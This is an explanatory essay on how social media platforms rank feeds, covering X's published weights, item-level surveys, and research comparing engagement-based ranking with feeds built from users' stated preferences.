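# Asking social media users what they want to see, and ranking feeds on the answers

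## How feeds are ranked and how platforms ask users what they want

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform ranks for each person, mostly by predicting what that person will click, like, share or watch. Several large platforms also ask users what they think of the posts they see and use the answers in the ranking. Users' answers can conflict with their behavior. For example, someone may watch a video to the end and then say it wasn't worth their time.

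When a user opens X, its servers gather a few thousand posts they might see, some from accounts they follow and some from strangers. For each post, a model makes about 60 predictions, such as how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. It keeps the top 50, because later safety checks may remove a few, and shows the user 35. These numbers come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026.

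Facebook uses the same basic approach. Its owner, Meta, describes a Feed system that draws on thousands of signals, such as the language Ines uses and how often she comments on videos, and runs more than 100 prediction models. *Facebook Reels AI system*, which Meta updated in June 2026, describes a lightweight model that cuts the pool of short videos to between 10 and 100 candidates before the final predictions and scoring.

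### The ranking formula

The weighted sum is the ranking formula:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the estimated probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Twitter (now X) published its weights in 2023. It was the first major platform to do so, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes the same weighted sum in the company's 2025 code, and X kept that formula when it changed its prediction model in 2026.

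The weights change a good deal. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that a reply counted for 13.5 in 2023 and for 5 in August 2026. They also distinguish the predictions, which are forecasts that can turn out right or wrong, from the weights, which are the company's decision about how much each reaction should count.

Suppose two posts compete for the top of Ines's feed, both from accounts she follows. Post A is a sneering remark about a football referee. Post B is a long explanation of how to mend a leaking roof. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the first three weights below, which are X's from August 2026. The survey weight and the probabilities are invented.

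| Prediction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.086 | 0.001 | −0.043 |
| **Score on three predictions** | | | **0.194** | | **0.107** |
| Would say "worth my time" | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
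| **Score with the survey term** | | | **0.344** | | **0.407** |

On the first three predictions alone, the referee post ranks well above the roof post, because Ines is likely to argue about the referee. The fourth row adds an estimate of how she would answer if asked whether the post was worth her time. In this example, that moves the roof post to the top only if the survey term has a weight above about 0.29. At a weight of 0.2, the platform could truthfully say that it uses surveys in ranking, and Ines would still see the referee post first.

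The large negative weight on "not interested", like X's other weights, multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of people who already have. When X published its August weights, which included −234 for a report, people divided 234 by 0.5, the weight for a like, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to the code to correct this. Antipov explains that reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would barely affect the score.

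When survey answers are added to a sum, any term can still make up for any other at a fixed rate, so a post that Ines would call a waste of time can come first if she is likely enough to reply to it. Li and Gao call this fungibility, and they tested an alternative in a simulation built on tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts from low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. A gate that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes reduced that advantage without lowering overall engagement. A platform could build the same kind of gate on predicted survey answers instead.

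Published weights change over time and only partly determine how posts are ranked. Mick, a user who reads each release of X's code, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 by early December 2026. After adding up the weighted scores, X makes further adjustments, such as multiplying the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75 and marking down an author's second and third posts. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also objected that outsiders cannot check whether the published code is the code X runs.

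The formula is also counting more of what people do without fully choosing to. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that it had no term for how long a user lingers on a post, since people linger on trash that they would never share. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second of viewing a small positive weight. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that Elon Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict how long users view posts and whether they finish reading them.

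### Engagement, surveys and controls

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines terms for these measures. It followed a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven platforms. Much of what outsiders know about the practice comes from that workshop and from leaked Facebook documents, so it leans towards information that companies chose to share or failed to keep secret.

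**Engagement** is an action a user takes on a post, such as clicking, liking, sharing or watching. One of the Reels predictions, for example, is how long a user will watch. **Retention** is whether users keep coming back, measured for example by daily users or sessions per user. Increasing one may not increase the other. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking videos for clicks to ranking them for a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short run, but the company reported that retention rose in the long run.

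An **item-level survey** is a question about one post, usually shown to a random sample of views. Facebook's "worth your time" question is the best-known example, and YouTube asks people to rate videos from one to five stars. Random sampling is useful because a small fraction of users produces most of a platform's likes and comments, while a survey lets the platform choose whom to ask, though not who answers. Only a tiny share of views carries a question, so the platform trains a survey-prediction model on the answers to estimate how any user would answer about any post. The fourth row of Ines's table is an estimate of this kind. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used item-level surveys.

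Meta sorts its many predictions for Facebook's Feed into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The "worth your time" prediction is in the second group. The first group, which contains the stronger indicators, includes predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time, but also of whether a user wants to see more or less from the person or page behind the post.

A **user-level survey** asks about a person's overall experience, mood or attitude. In 2023 YouTube showed users a list of complaints about that day's homepage, including too many clickbait videos and too few new topics, and asked which applied. Meta's TRIPS survey asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Because these answers aren't tied to a single post, they can't simply be added as rows in the table.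 Platforms use them mainly to judge whether a change to the ranking helped.

A **user control** is a button or setting, always available, that lets a user change what the feed shows. Facebook's "Show less", for example, temporarily lowers the score of a post and of others like it. A control differs from a survey in that the user, rather than the platform, starts the exchange. Platforms have used "see more" and "see less" for both, so the wording doesn't distinguish them. Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement rather than a control, partly because other people can see it, so a user may press the button for a friend's benefit.

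A **holdout group** is a set of users whom a platform keeps on the old system so that it can compare them with users who get a change. Instagram used one in 2020 to test a series of product changes. Users who had the changes reported bullying as often as the holdout group did, but described it as less severe.

### What it means to maximize something

Critics say that platforms maximize engagement, and people who work at the platforms deny it. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, wrote in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that Instagram's ranking aims to create value for users, not to keep them on the app for as long as possible. The two sides may be talking about different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximize something.

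Platforms define what they are optimizing for at four levels. The highest is the goal of the company or of a whole team, such as daily users or revenue. The second is what a team must achieve over six to twelve months, which it measures by comparing users who received its new features with a holdout group that did not. The third is the launch test that each new feature must pass, an experiment that typically runs for one or two weeks and tracks figures such as clicks and posts viewed. The lowest is the set of weights in the ranking formula. A company can sincerely pursue retention at the highest level while its formula consists almost entirely of engagement predictions.

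Platforms have a practical reason to predict engagement rather than retention. Retention is measured per person over weeks or months, so a model can't predict it for a single post as easily as it can predict a like. Engineers therefore predict engagement and look for the weights on different kinds of engagement that will bring people back. Those weights are hard to find because experiments would have to be large, long and numerous to cover more than a few combinations. Records of past behaviour are plentiful but misleading, because users who comment a lot differ from those who don't in ways unrelated to the ranking. Workshop participants had only rules of thumb, such as that a long comment or a bookmark is worth more than a quick tap.

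The levels can also conflict, as two older cases show. Facebook once switched off several quality terms for a random group of users, chiefly those that push down clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts. These users were viewing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the scores of tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group. In both cases, a two-week launch test would probably have led a company that cares about retention to the wrong decision.

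A team may add a term based on survey answers to the ranking formula, but if the launch test counts only clicks and views, only changes that raise clicks and views will pass.

### What chronological feeds cost

A platform could instead show the newest posts first. Many once did, or used some other simple rule, but Instagram and Twitter both switched to ranked feeds in 2016. Instagram said it switched because people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from their close connections. The other reason for ranking is that people visit less often and spend less time on a platform when its feed is chronological.

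The published figures on chronological feeds are dated. In a 2018 Facebook experiment, time spent fell by 3% after ten days on a roughly chronological feed and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020, a similar change cut average time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several companies at the workshop reported that in their long-running experiments, time spent and retention fell substantially and the losses lasted months or years.

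These comparisons show that the whole ranking system holds people's attention better than a nearly chronological feed. They don't isolate the effect of the engagement predictions, because the ranked feeds also used quality terms and many other components. Those other components may explain why untrustworthy sources made up a larger share of what people saw in the chronological feeds of 2020, 70% larger on Facebook and 20% larger on Instagram. The experiments also don't measure what would happen if everyone switched at once and people who post began to post differently.

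Later evidence from X is more mixed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more. Moving the other way had a mild, statistically insignificant effect on engagement, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). That paper also simulated a chronological feed for every user at once. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but rose in a third of the runs.

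Comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones is also becoming less meaningful. Most of what people see in Instagram's Reels comes from accounts they don't follow, and showing the newest videos first is not very practical when the candidates are all the videos on the platform. The platform has to use some kind of prediction to choose among them, but it still has to decide what to predict.

Time spent doesn't show whether Ines was glad of the time. What she wants may mean what her behaviour implies (her revealed preference), what she says when asked (her stated preference), or what she would stand by after thinking it over (her reflective preference). The methods for learning this differ mainly in how much thinking they require. Answering a one-tap question under a post takes a second, and so does asking to see less. Researchers have also asked people which posts they regret, messaged them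 several times a day to ask how they feel, and interviewed them about their values to build a feed from the answers. The slowest method is the citizens' panel, whose members hear evidence and argue with one another before they decide what feeds should promote.

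## What makes a preference reflective

A platform can infer Ines's revealed preference from what she does and record her stated preference by asking her. It can't record her reflective preference the same way, because that depends partly on what she would say if she thought for longer.

Any two of stated, revealed and reflective preference can differ. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, illustrates a gap between stated and revealed preference by contrasting the music he claims to like with the music he plays. Revealed and reflective preference differ if Ines watches clips of road accidents until midnight but, had she thought about it, would rather have gone to bed. Stated and reflective preference differ if she asks for more foreign news because it sounds like the right answer, but wouldn't give up any football for it. Her behaviour and her answers can also match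 each other but not her reflective preference. For example, she might watch a video of a dog being rescued, say it was worth her time, and change her mind on learning that the makers had put the dog in danger.

Other writers use different names for roughly the same target. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines that value in terms of users' deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* describes a proposal from the research group Forethought to optimize for "long-term user endorsement".

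### Desires about desires

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) shows how little a single view reveals about a person's preferences. When someone skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds, the platform records the same behavior whatever the reason. They may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video may only have caught their eye, and they may have no preference between the two, prefer the one they skipped, or think both a waste of time and want something else. They may have watched because they hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them.

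Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that choices alone can't show what a person prefers. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack.

The ashamed smoker has a desire about one of his own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Frankfurt (1971) built an account of free will on this idea. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to actually move one to act. Lecture notes from Pomona College use Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts and has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. He wants to feel his patients' craving so that he can understand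 it, but he doesn't want it to make him take drugs.

Frankfurt also compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wishes he didn't, and takes it anyway, and he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he should act on. The willing addict couldn't stop either, but he is delighted with his addiction. All three take the drug, so a system that ranked by behaviour would offer them all more of it.

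Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply a similar idea to recommender systems, calling preferences about preferences "meta-preferences". A programme Ines likes is a guilty pleasure if she wishes she didn't like it, and a righteous pleasure if she is content to like it. Feeds can change people's tastes, and Ashton and Franklin argue that only meta-preferences can separate the changes a user welcomes from those she doesn't.

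### What people choose and what they experience

People can also choose badly without any inner conflict, because they misjudge what an experience was like. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, and economists infer it from the choice. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. In the paper's example, a patient with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't mind which toaster he uses, so the two have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

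People with normal memories make related mistakes. In one experiment, 32 participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus more. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased towards the end. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people remember an episode roughly as the average of its worst (or best) moment and its end, and its length hardly matters.

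This could distort a survey at the end of a social media session, since people often complain about how long they spend there. If Ines watches two hours of dull clips and the last few are lovely, she may remember the session as a good one. The experiments covered only short episodes in which people were passive, and none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments, so it's uncertain how well the rule applies to feeds. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how good it was on average.

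Even a perfect record of Ines's experience wouldn't be enough to establish what she wants on reflection. Kahneman and colleagues apply their standard only given a separate value judgment that pleasure and pain are the relevant criterion, and they don't think pleasure and pain are all that people care about.

### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The model treats the platform as a well-meaning host that wants its users to be happy but can see only how much they consume.

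Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a considering self, and sees posts one at a time. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the considering self decides whether to stay. The considering self also decides whether to open the app, and the model measures the user's welfare by that self's preferences alone.

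The outcome depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the considering self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time a post takes.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the considering self is still interested.
- p is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

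On average, the considering self wants 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it, but the session continues until a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs W. So:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

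Suppose Ines's time is worth 1 point per post (W = 1) and a post is worth 1.5 points to her while she is interested. The table applies the formulas to five versions of her feed.

| Feed | p | q | Posts per session | Value to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.9 | 13 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
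| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 6.5 |

Making the feed more moreish lengthens Ines's sessions from 10 posts to 13 but reduces their value to her from 5 points to 2. Making it interesting for longer also lengthens them to 13 posts, but raises their value to 6.5. The platform can't distinguish these two changes by session length alone. If it keeps increasing p, her sessions grow to 15 posts, when they are worth nothing to her. Any further increase makes her quit, so the platform would see her engagement rise steadily until she suddenly went "cold turkey".

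Some moreishness can be good for users, because posts that are hard to resist may also be better. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + p, the value to Ines is highest when p is about 0.68. Her sessions are then 12 posts long and worth 9.7 points. A platform that maximized session length would raise p to about 0.93, where she sees 24 posts and gains nothing.

Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. A user who is choosing deliberately can spend longer on a long series of instructional videos than on one short video that would have answered her question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best feed available, the most engaging feed is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer with less valuable posts. They also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly harmless if no posts are very moreish and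 all are about equally valuable.

They would use surveys to find out whether a platform's content is more like junk food or more like salad. They don't propose optimizing for the answers, because surveys yield far less data than behaviour does. The simplest test is to compare engagement and satisfaction across many changes to a feed. If the changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely less on engagement. If the two rise together, it can keep using its behavioural data.

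The platform could also ask people after each session how satisfied they were and compare the answers with session length. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the posts are probably both valuable and very moreish, and the platform might help people stop.

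These two tests can give conflicting results. In the "more moreish" feed in the table, p is lower than q, and the model implies that a session of 20 posts is worth 3.3 points to Ines on average, while a session of five is worth almost nothing. A platform that compared only her sessions would find that the long ones were better. It could easily miss that the change to the feed had reduced the value of her sessions by an average of 3 points.

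A platform could instead ask people how long they had wanted to stay and subtract that from how long they did stay. The difference is a measure of moreishness, and in that same feed it is 3 posts. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimizing it, since someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

### The argument for ranking on survey answers

The case for adding survey answers to the ranking formula has four premises:

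1. Engagement mixes impulse with considered want.
2. Where the two conflict, the considered want has the better claim to decide what the feed shows.
3. A survey answer lies nearer to the considered want than engagement does.
4. A model can predict survey answers well enough for a platform to rank on them.

Engagement is very likely a mixture. Besides the six readings of a twelve-second view, Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and still had them in place in the final weeks, without any reward. People would have no use for such limits if they wanted to do everything they did on their phones.

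Whether people's considered wants should count for more than their other wants is a question about values. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the answer by treating the considering self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants a drug but wishes he didn't, makes that assumption attractive. But second-order desires may not always be what a person really wants, and someone might sometimes be freer acting on first-order desires they wish they didn't have. The notes from Pomona College raise both possibilities. For example, a man who grew up believing that dancing is sinful may wish he didn't want to dance, and that wish may deserve less weight than his desire to dance.

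Brown describes a case in which someone's behaviour reflected something she didn't yet know about herself. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". She probably wouldn't have asked for these recommendations, but she came to endorse what they had prompted her to see. Her case is more a reason to distrust what people say before they have thought about something than a reason to rank impulse above reflection.

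The premise also needs less defence if it is only about who should decide, not what is good for people. Khosrowi and Beck argue in *Like It or Not* (2026) that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate. If they are right, a platform can't assume that satisfying Ines's reflective preferences will make her better off. It could still hold that her considered view of her own feed should count for more than her impulses.

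Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they predict how users would answer survey questions about individual items, and that at least one of these predictions correlated with long-term retention. Other predictions did not. Whether a prediction correlated depended on the question's wording and on how the platform defined retention.

### Four hard cases for survey answers

The easiest premise to doubt is that a survey answer is closer to what a user wants on reflection. Suppose Ines sees the question "Was this post worth your time?" and taps "yes" within two seconds, already scrolling. She could have answered on impulse, and her "yes" may mean only that the post was funny.

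A fast answer can still be useful, because the user is at least judging the post, while viewing time also includes the seconds she spent listening to her spouse. Averaging many quick answers will remove most of the random error, but it won't remove any bias towards posts that appeal to impulse. A platform could test for that bias by making some users wait before they answer, or asking them for a reason, and seeing whether the answers shift.

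Aspirational answers err in a different direction. Ines skims a long article on pension reform and says it was worth her time. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which borrows the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics to study language models, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses. Ines may sincerely want to be someone who cares about pensions without wanting that interest to fill her evenings, much as Frankfurt's doctor wanted the craving but not the drug. A platform that filled her feed with pension reform would be treating a second-order desire as a second-order volition. It can reduce the problem by asking about posts she has just read rather than topics in general, since she then has some idea of how much time and attention they take.

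War footage shows why the wording of a survey question matters. The footage distresses Ines, but she wants to see some of it because she thinks she should know what is happening. Its experienced utility is negative, yet it belongs in the feed she would choose on reflection. If the platform asks "Did you enjoy this?", she will say no and the platform will rank the footage lower. If it asks whether the post was worth her time, she may say yes. The premise can therefore be true only of answers to a particular question, not of survey answers in general.

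Ines reads a lot of gossip about the private lives of actors. She has thought about it and decided that it's harmless and gives her something to laugh about with her sister, so it is a righteous pleasure in Ashton and Franklin's terms. But the words "worth your time" make her think of self-improvement, and she taps "no". In this case, her clicks may be closer to her reflective preference than her answer is. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for something similar when they say that a sensible host wouldn't get rid of the chips altogether.

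These cases don't rule out a weaker premise, that answers to a well-chosen question contain some information about what users want on reflection that engagement lacks. That is a good reason to add a survey term to the formula, but not to remove the engagement terms, which would sometimes correct the survey's mistakes.

### Reflection comes in degrees

Someone who favours surveys can accept all of this and reply that reflection comes in degrees. Ines's two-second answer doesn't have to be her final judgment; it only needs a little more thought behind it than a click. This reply also deals with another question in the Pomona notes, about why anyone should stop at second-order desires when there could be third- and fourth-order ones. A platform can compare two methods of asking without finding the highest level of reflection.

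The Knight-Georgetown Institute regards the settings and controls that people choose as the most robust evidence of long-term value, though only a fraction of users adopt them. A platform without these controls could look at which accounts people follow, or survey a sample of users. If a user hasn't answered directly, the platform can predict their answers from other people's. The institute also suggests having small groups of users work intensively on what a feed should promote, and using outside surveys of users' regret to check whether these methods are working.

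The problem with this reply is that asking people to think more may change their preference instead of uncovering it. Brown accepts some psychologists' view that people construct certain preferences only when asked about them, and imagines a lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in it. The form of the question also matters. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people considered descriptions of long and short painful episodes, like the two trials with cold water. They almost always chose the short episode when they compared the two directly, but when they judged such episodes one by one, most followed the peak-end rule and in effect favoured the long one.

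Item-level surveys ask about posts one by one. If a platform instead asked Ines which of two posts she would rather have seen, it might get a different ranking, and she might sincerely hold both views at the time. We can still choose between the two rankings. People who compared the painful episodes directly could see that one was longer, and everyone agrees that length matters once they notice it. A platform could show Ines both sets of her answers and ask which she would keep.

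## How far what people say they want differs from what they engage with

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether ranking posts by engagement also shows people the posts they say they want. They studied Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Users only slightly preferred the posts that Twitter's ranking chose to the newest posts from accounts they followed, and when the posts were political, they preferred the newest ones.

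### An audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users through a website that pays people for small online tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter would have shown each user and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all these posts, shown in random order. Some people took part up to four times, so the audit covers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

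For each post, users said how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If the post was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right.

Twitter's ranking selected angrier political posts. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues report that 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. The two feeds contained about the same number of political posts, so the ranking mainly changed which ones people saw.

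The ranked posts also made users feel worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. Users felt both happier and angrier after seeing them. Milli and colleagues had expected the posts to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention.

Milli and colleagues scored whether users wanted each post, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Ranked posts averaged 0.53 and chronological posts 0.51, so users said yes to more than half the posts in both feeds. Among political posts, the ranked ones averaged 0.47 and the chronological ones 0.52. These differences are small, but Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform when it ranked their feed. They apparently spent that extra time on posts they wanted hardly any more than the newest ones.

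### A feed rebuilt from the answers

Milli and colleagues then built another feed for each user from the roughly twenty posts the user had rated. They kept the ten posts with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they first subtracted half a point from the score of any post hostile to the other side.

The table compares three feeds with the chronological one. Differences are in standard deviations, which here measure how much users' chronological feeds differed from one another. For example, the 0.47 in the first row means the average rating for the author's anger rose from about 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 4.

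| Difference from the chronological feed | Twitter's ranking | Rebuilt from answers | Rebuilt, with hostile posts marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger the reader felt | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness the reader felt | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

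The feed that Milli and colleagues rebuilt from users' answers was much less angry and partisan than Twitter's, though still slightly angrier than the chronological feed. Users wanted far more of its posts, which was inevitable because the researchers had picked posts that users said they wanted. The drops in anger and partisanship are more informative because the researchers weren't selecting for them.

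The feed ranked on users' answers was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer posts from political opponents. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed, at 33% of political posts compared with 34%. Ranking on these answers could therefore show people more of what they already agree with.

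Twitter's ranking raised the share of political posts written by users' political opponents from 11% in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked one. This may partly explain why users wanted the ranked political posts less. If Ines is left-wing and the ranking shows her more right-wing posts, she may say she doesn't want them because she disagrees with them, and more time to think might not change her answer.

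The version that penalized hostile posts avoided most of this problem. The half-point penalty was too small to put a post the user didn't want above one she did, so it only broke ties. It still cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political posts, and users got just as much of what they had asked for. This was possible because a "yes" doesn't show which of two wanted posts a user would rather see. If users had rated posts from one to ten, there would have been fewer ties, and reducing hostility might have meant ranking some posts they preferred lower.

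Both rebuilt feeds drew on very few posts, and Twitter had chosen about half of them to attract engagement. Ines might welcome a civil post from a conservative, but there may not be one among the twenty. A platform has thousands of posts to choose from, so its results could be quite different.

### Feeds that people curated by hand

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave people a two-part survey, then asked a smaller group of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together a news feed themselves. In the survey, people first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't engage with them more.

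Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who engaged with low-quality news and then gave it one coin or none. They turned away four people who showed no such gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap, not how common it is. They also told people to be instinctive in one part of the survey and gave them time to reflect in the other. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how often people act on impulse when they scroll through their own feeds.

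In the interview, each participant chose one of three invented users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants said what values should guide that user's feed, then chose posts for it from a set of 15 and put them in order. All were real Facebook posts, some from reliable news outlets and fact-checkers, others from conspiracy sites and highly partisan pages. Kim and colleagues then showed participants an "engagement-maximizing" feed, which ordered the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook.

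To compare the two feeds, they used rank-biased overlap, a measure of how similar two ordered lists are that gives most weight to the top. It takes the share of posts that the lists have in common in first place, then in the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these shares with shrinking weights:

RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

A₁ is the share of posts the two orders have in common in first place, A₂ the share in the top two, and so on. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. The table compares an engagement feed ordered A, B, C, D with three other orders of the same posts, using p = 0.5.

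| Posts counted from the top | Weight | B, A, C, D | A, B, D, C | D, C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 or more | 0.125 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rank-biased overlap** | | **0.50** | **0.96** | **0.21** |

The first two orders each swap one pair of neighbours, but the swap at the top lowers the score far more.

The feeds that participants curated overlapped less with the engagement feed than random feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. A random feed will share some posts with the top of the engagement feed by chance, so participants must have tended to discard the most engaging posts or move them down. But everyone worked with the same 15 posts and a single engagement feed, and the measure depends heavily on the top of the list. Two or three posts that most participants disliked could therefore have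 produced much of the result.

Participants put more credible sources near the top than the engagement feed did. The difference inevitably shrank further down because there were so few posts. Four participants produced feeds close to the engagement feed. Two did this on purpose, reasoning that a company would want to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so their choices didn't match what they said they valued.

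The curated feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did, though they leaned left overall and the engagement feed leaned right. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking on stated preferences doesn't necessarily lead to echo chambers.

### Why the two studies disagree about opposing views

People who rated posts from their own Twitter feeds favoured their own side, while people who curated a feed for someone else kept a mixture. One likely reason is that balance is a property of a whole feed. Ines might say no to each of five conservative posts and still object to a feed with no conservatives in it, but she can't express that objection by answering a yes-or-no question about each post. Kim's participants could see the whole feed as they built it, and one of them deliberately put Fox News next to CNN.

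Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were also choosing for invented users rather than for themselves. People may think an undecided 18-year-old should hear both sides without wanting to hear both themselves. Similarly, Facebook users asked whether a post was "good for the world" were judging more than whether they wanted to see it. Kim and colleagues used invented users so that participants wouldn't feel judged on their own tastes, but participants still had to explain every choice to a researcher on a video call. Some may have included opposing views because that seemed responsible.

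The two studies used different posts, too. Kim and colleagues chose posts from across the political spectrum, including some from mainstream outlets, whereas many of the opposing posts in the Twitter audit may have been hostile. Also, six of the 20 curators were independents, who may care more about hearing from both parties.

I trust the Twitter audit more on what people will accept in their own feeds, since it used those feeds and had 40 times as many participants. The curation study is better evidence that people can value a mixture when asked about the whole feed. To test this explanation, researchers could ask the same people to rate posts from their own feeds one by one and then arrange those posts into a feed.

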